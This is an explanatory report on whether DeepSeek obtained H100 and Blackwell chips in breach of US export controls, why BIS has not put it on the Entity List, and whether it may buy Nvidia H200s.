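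Early purchase cannot explain any H100 in China, so if DeepSeek's alleged 10,000 H100s exist, the company either used them abroad or obtained smuggled chips. Rental would fit the State Department official's claim that DeepSeek had "access" to H100s. It fits less well with the three Reuters sources who said DeepSeek had procured the chips, or with Liang Wenfeng's reported remark that the company built all its own clusters. There is no public record of where any of these H100s are located.

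The Blackwells behind V4 reached the market after the 2023 rule, so DeepSeek could not legally have bought them without a licence, even for a data centre abroad. If the official who placed them in Inner Mongolia was right, somebody broke the law to get them there. The hardware fingerprints are as consistent with rented chips as with smuggled ones.

If DeepSeek rented the Blackwells, their legal status depends on unpublished facts. DeepSeek trained V4 before the November 2026 rule, so only the earlier rules apply. Suppose it used 2,400 chips for V4-Pro. In a data centre with 6,000 similar chips, it would have been a minority user and outside BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. In one with 4,000, it would have been the main user, and the supplier might have needed a licence if it knew this when it shipped the chips. Investigators would therefore first need to know where the chips were and, if they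 were rented, what share of the computing power DeepSeek used and what the supplier knew about its customer.

In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), the guidance did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, until further notice. It did not excuse an unlicensed shipment or a false declaration.

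### The listing that stalled

In 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but the Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026.

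A listing would change little for Blackwells, which DeepSeek already needs a licence to buy. It would matter more for ordinary American technology and for the H200, since BIS would refuse by default applications that it now judges case by case. It could also stop DeepSeek from renting H200s inside China, because a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires licensed buyers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

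How BIS worded a listing would matter too. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, criticised the Megaspeed listing for lacking a footnote that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. The footnote is relevant to Nvidia because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of its AI chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission mainly affects slower ones.

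### Why the government has not acted

Trade policy is the best-supported explanation for why DeepSeek was not listed, because people familiar with the decision gave that reason. It also fits the diplomacy of the time. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025). Blacklisting China's best-known AI company could have endangered that truce.

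The government was willing to list an Alibaba subsidiary a year later, so concern about Beijing did not rule out every listing. But that subsidiary was in Singapore, and the Megaspeed scandal had put the administration under heavy pressure. Officials also disagreed about who was to blame for the delay over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce "had the pen", while President Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

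Weak evidence is a less convincing explanation for why DeepSeek has not been listed, since the committee had already approved the listing. That approval does not show that officials could prove smuggling, because the committee may have relied on DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military rather than on its chips. Weak evidence could more easily explain why there has been no prosecution. According to Deccan Herald, even the official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells described their use only as a possible violation.

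The government may also have evidence that it can't use openly. The same official would not say how the government had learned about the Blackwells. If the information came from an informant or intercepted messages, a trial could expose the source. The need to protect a source would not have prevented a listing, because BIS doesn't have to publish its evidence.

Finally, DeepSeek may have rented chips without breaking any clear rule. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that Commerce had left remote access open despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk. She was writing about reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models abroad, but DeepSeek could have used the same gap. That would explain why there has been no charge over rented chips, but not why there has been none over any Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

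### Whether DeepSeek may buy H200s

BIS has not listed DeepSeek, so a seller can still apply to supply it with H200s. The January 2026 rule requires the seller to certify that the chips will not serve military users. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that Nvidia's experience with DeepSeek shows why such certifications are unreliable, and he wanted strict enforcement even if it ended H200 sales to China. Nvidia and David Sacks favoured sales as a way to discourage Chinese rivals such as Huawei.

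The Pentagon has identified some of the Chinese companies approved to buy H200s or comparable AMD chips as having military ties, according to The Korea Times, which does not name DeepSeek among the approved buyers. Approval to buy H200s may not matter for now, because Nvidia said in November, during Jensen Huang's brief absence as chief executive, that it would stop selling them to China, according to a newspaper column reposted as Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. The column does not report whether Huang kept that policy after his return.
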